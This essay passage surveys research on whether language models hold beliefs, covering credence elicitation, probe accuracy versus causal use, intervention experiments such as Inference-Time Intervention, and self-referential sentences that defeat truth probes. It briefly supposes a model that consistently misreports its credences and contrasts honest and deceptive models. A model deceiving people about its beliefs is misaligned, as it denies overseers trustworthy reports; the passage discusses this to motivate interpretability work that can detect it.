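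This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had something like a credence. It also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 doubt that a model's behaviour is rich enough to reveal stable beliefs. For the best models, asking once for a probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other answers, so asking directly may often be enough. But nothing in the study gave the models a reason to mislead. If a model gave consistently deceptive answers to all 16 prompts, z would measure the credence it was pretending to have, so researchers would still want to examine its hidden states.

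### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

The working definition so far treats a belief as a state that tracks whether a claim is true and guides behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a signal can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | A signal that could meet it without being a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly right on claims the model should know | "True and easy to verify online" |
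| Coherence | The values obey logic and probability and don't change when a claim is reworded | What is true in the world of a consistent novel |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works for every subject | What an encyclopedia would state |
| Use | The model relies on the signal, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | How probable a text is, if the model uses this to judge truth |

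The signal must be accurate because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. This condition applies only to claims the model is likely to get right. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts with remarks about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the rain.

One objection to requiring accuracy is that a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could have reasonable beliefs that are nearly all false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but they prefer accuracy to reasonableness because checking what is true is much easier than working out what a model should have concluded from most of the internet. A more practical problem is that researchers can check accuracy only on settled claims, where truth coincides with properties such as common belief. Labelled probes have the same problem.

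We can test a model's credences for coherence without knowing the right answers. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Coherence also applies to compound sentences and rewording. For example, a model should give the same credence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But many signals other than belief can also be perfectly consistent, as the theorems about CCS showed for negation.

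People contradict themselves and still have beliefs, so a model's beliefs need not be perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence for talk of beliefs to be useful, and they set no threshold. A model may also give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt presented the choice as a bet, even when the stakes were equivalent. Their decisions under every description still tracked the same number z, so the inconsistency could arise in the step from belief to answer.

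Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief should be over time. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can change their conclusions. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, roughly half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A probe that gives different readings after different reasoning may therefore be working correctly.

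Uniformity matters because it would let researchers read beliefs in areas where they have no labels. If one direction represents truth about cities, numbers and job candidates alike, researchers can use a probe trained on cities to check what a model believes about a candidate. The evidence for such a direction is mixed. A model could instead store its beliefs about geography and arithmetic in unrelated ways and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that such a model would in some sense have beliefs, though no single representation of them.

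The uniformity condition is meant to be practical, so whether a signal meets it depends on the available tools. For example, if researchers learned to look in later layers for more complicated sentences, that rule would count as one uniform method. This is sensible, but it means that a signal that fails the condition could later meet it because researchers understand the model better, even if the model hasn't changed.

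### Use

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use requirement with a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers shift the model's hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief. This test is more demanding than asking it whether the sentence about umbrellas is true, because the recommendation depends on combining the belief with a goal.

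High probe accuracy can't replace a test of whether changing the signal changes the model's output. Researchers fit a probe's weights separately from the weights that the model's later layers apply to the hidden state. If those layers give no weight to a direction, moving the state along it won't change the output, however well a probe can read it. In Ghosh's tests on personas, for example, probe readings correlated strongly with the models' answers, but removing the truth directions barely reduced the persona's effect.

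The same problem appears in the example of the uncle whose share tips are always wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that he buys shares based on his own forecasts. The reversed forecasts his relative uses contain information about the market but don't affect what the uncle does, so they aren't the uncle's beliefs.

It is easy to say how a model should use a grammatical signal. If researchers change the stored number of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". It can be hard to say the same for a belief, because the effect of changing it depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from representing the truth accurately, but they should respond to the change in opposite ways. If an intervention doesn't have the expected effect, the signal may not be a belief, or the researchers may have misjudged the model's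 goal.

### Separating directions and shifting directions

A probe can also fail an intervention test because the direction that best separates true from false statements isn't the one along which the model's own representation changes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* draws this distinction for contrast pairs. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden states of the two texts in a pair. A separating direction n puts them on opposite sides of a boundary:

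sign of n·h₁ = −(sign of n·h₂)

A shifting direction t leads from one text to the other, for some distance α that can differ between pairs:

h₁ = h₂ + αt

We can picture the hidden states as dots on a sheet of paper to see how the directions t and n can differ. True statements lie one step to the right of the centre and false ones one step to the left, so t, the direction in which truth moves a dot, points right. If a second feature, such as the formality of the wording, moves dots straight up or down, the true statements form a vertical stripe on the right and the false ones form one on the left. The boundary between the stripes is also vertical, so n, which is perpendicular to it, points right too.

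Now suppose that formality moves a dot diagonally, up and to the right. Both stripes and the boundary then lean to the right. The direction n is perpendicular to the boundary, so it now points down and to the right. But t still points straight right, because a false statement and its true counterpart are equally formal.

If the diagonal is at 45 degrees, this is the same arrangement as in the earlier example of famous and obscure cities, with n along (1, −1) and t along (1, 0). An intervention that shifts a false statement at (−1, 0) along t can move it to its true counterpart at (1, 0), while a shift along n can move it to (0, −1). A probe with the weights (1, −1) gives both end points a score of 1, so its scores don't distinguish the two interventions. But a true statement with less formal wording would be at (0, −1), so the shift along n changes two features at once, and the model may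 respond to either.

The directions n and t can be very far apart. If formality moves a dot along a line only 10 degrees above the horizontal, they are 80 degrees apart. With no noise, a probe along n would still classify every statement correctly.

The same distinction applies to methods that don't use labels. The consistency loss in CCS requires the two scores in a pair to cancel out, so CCS searches for n. The differences between paired states lie along t, so their top principal component tends toward t. If the direction for truth overlaps with the directions for other features, the two methods can find different directions even when they give the same answers.

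### Changing what a model says is true

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the directions they had found affect a model's answers. They showed Llama-2 two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for it to label. As it processed the third statement, they added a probe's direction to the hidden states around the end of the statement. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. For false statements they calculated

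effect = (D after the shift − D before the shift) / (D for true statements − D before the shift)

where D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and measured the change toward FALSE in the same way.

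| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with and without "not": logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with and without "not": CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities with and without "not": difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text: logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
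| Likely and unlikely text: difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference of means had a much larger effect on the answers. We would expect this from the drawing, because logistic regression is fitted to find a separating direction, while the difference of means gives the shifting direction if other features are balanced between true and false statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the methods differed much less.

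The last row is harder to explain. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text classified true and false statements poorly, yet adding this direction to false statements produced an effect of about 0.7 in both models. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable text. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's judgements of truth without being a direction for truth. The experiment also explicitly prompted the model to label statements, so it doesn't show whether the model would use the same direction to give advice about umbrellas.

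Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed the answers that models write. They worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. They trained a probe on each head's output in LLaMA-7B, using questions from TruthfulQA, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. As the model wrote each token of an answer, they shifted the output of those heads in the truthful direction:

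new head output = old head output + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. The table compares several choices of θ, each at its best strength. The main score is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Direction | Truthful × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
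|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% |
| CCS | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| Logistic regression | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 28.8% |

The difference of means was again the most effective. It raised the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues take such results as a sign that models may represent how likely a statement is to be true even when they write falsehoods.

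Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. If the intervention had mainly improved the model's access to information it already contained, we would expect it to help more when the model only had to rank the right answer first. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more careful answering. Stronger shifts also made the model decline to comment more often. The same directions improved accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points on three other sets of questions, so the effect isn't entirely specific to TruthfulQA.

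### Tasks where the right credence is known

With ordinary facts, researchers can check whether a model's answer is right, but they can't calculate what its credence should be. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, used a task in which they could calculate the ideal credence. Over five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences stay the same, so an ideal assistant can use Bayes' rule to update its credences about them after each round.

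The study compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B: a Bayes-trained model, which learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, and a choice-trained model, which learned from the user's actual choices. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the choice-trained model 69%. Linear probes could decode credences about the user's preferences from both models, somewhat more accurately from the Bayes-trained one.

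To test use, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the models new beliefs. They averaged the hidden states from 500 examples in which the evidence strongly favoured one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and called the average v. They then mixed it into the model's own states:

new hidden state = ½ × old hidden state + ½ × v

A model that uses its beliefs properly should change its recommendation whenever the ideal assistant would and otherwise keep it the same. The average accuracy over these two kinds of case was 0.77 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.52, close to chance, for the choice-trained one. Mixing in a random vector barely changed the answers.

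The choice-trained model therefore seemed to make little use of the beliefs it contained. As further evidence, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed each model's decoded credences into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by nine percentage points for the choice-trained model but only two for the Bayes-trained model. Even in the Bayes-trained model, a probe could still read the belief in the upper layers, even though injecting a new one there no longer had any effect.

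The intervention was blunt, changing 33 tokens across eight layers, and editing a single token at one layer had no effect. An averaged hidden state also contains more than the belief a probe reads from it. The experiment therefore shows that something in those states affects the recommendation, but not that the probe's direction is responsible.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested the probe's own directions in a small transformer trained to predict symbols from an artificial process, a hidden Markov model. The process switches at random between three conditions that can't be observed directly, and each condition produces the symbols with different probabilities. An ideal observer can calculate the exact probability of each condition from the symbols so far. Those three probabilities are the correct belief for that sequence, and any such belief determines the correct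 prediction for the next symbol.

The researchers fitted one set of probes by ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error of the decoded beliefs, and another by ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. They then shifted the network's hidden states along each probe's directions to give it a new belief and compared its next prediction with the correct one.

| Probe | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the prediction after a shift |
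|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The least-squares probe decoded beliefs about 40 times more accurately, but shifting the states along its directions had almost no effect on the predictions. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the hidden states, the weight is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

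where λ is the size of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares has λ = 0. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the component that hardly varies dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01. In the transformer, a single component with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weights, and the network's output barely depended on it.

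Testing on new data, the usual safeguard against bad probes, wouldn't have helped here, because the least-squares probe still decoded beliefs more accurately than the ridge probe on sequences left out of training. Emneby and colleagues found a similar failure with probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Shifting the hidden states along the ridge direction roughly halved the error in the model's answers, while shifting them along the least-squares direction did no better than leaving them alone. In that case, testing the probes on new people would have exposed the problem.

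The ridge probe's success doesn't show that it works in general. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by checking which one gave the right outputs, because too large a penalty made the interventions less accurate again. Someone who wants to read a model's view of a disputed claim may not know the right output, and so couldn't choose the penalty this way. In addition, the theory is for regression on continuous quantities, but most truth probes use logistic regression on yes–no labels.

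### A sentence about its own probe

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that even a probe that met all four conditions would misjudge some sentences. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's result that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's example is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The probe is wrong either way, because the sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true. The argument applies whether or not the probe is linear, and English can express such a sentence for any probe that someone can describe.

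Allowing scores between 0 and 1 makes some self-referential sentences consistent, but not all. A probe could consistently give 0.5 to "This sentence is not true", because a sentence that is half true is also half untrue. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5." If the score is 0.5 or above, the sentence is entirely false and should score 0. If the score is below 0.5, the sentence is entirely true and should score 1.

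Jansma also tried the attack on a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary statements, but its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern. Jansma presents this only as an illustration. The logical argument is sound, but it shows only that every truth probe must fail on certain sentences about itself, and a probe that fails on all of those could still classify statements about chemistry correctly.

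The argument is less of a problem for a belief probe, which has to match the model's credence rather than the sentence's truth value. If a model has a credence of 0.5 in Jansma's sentence, a probe that reports 0.5 is correct whether or not the sentence is true. If the model firmly believes the sentence, the probe should give it a high score, even though the sentence is then false and the model is mistaken. A contradiction returns only if the model can work out what the probe will report and always forms the opposite belief, because no report could then be accurate.
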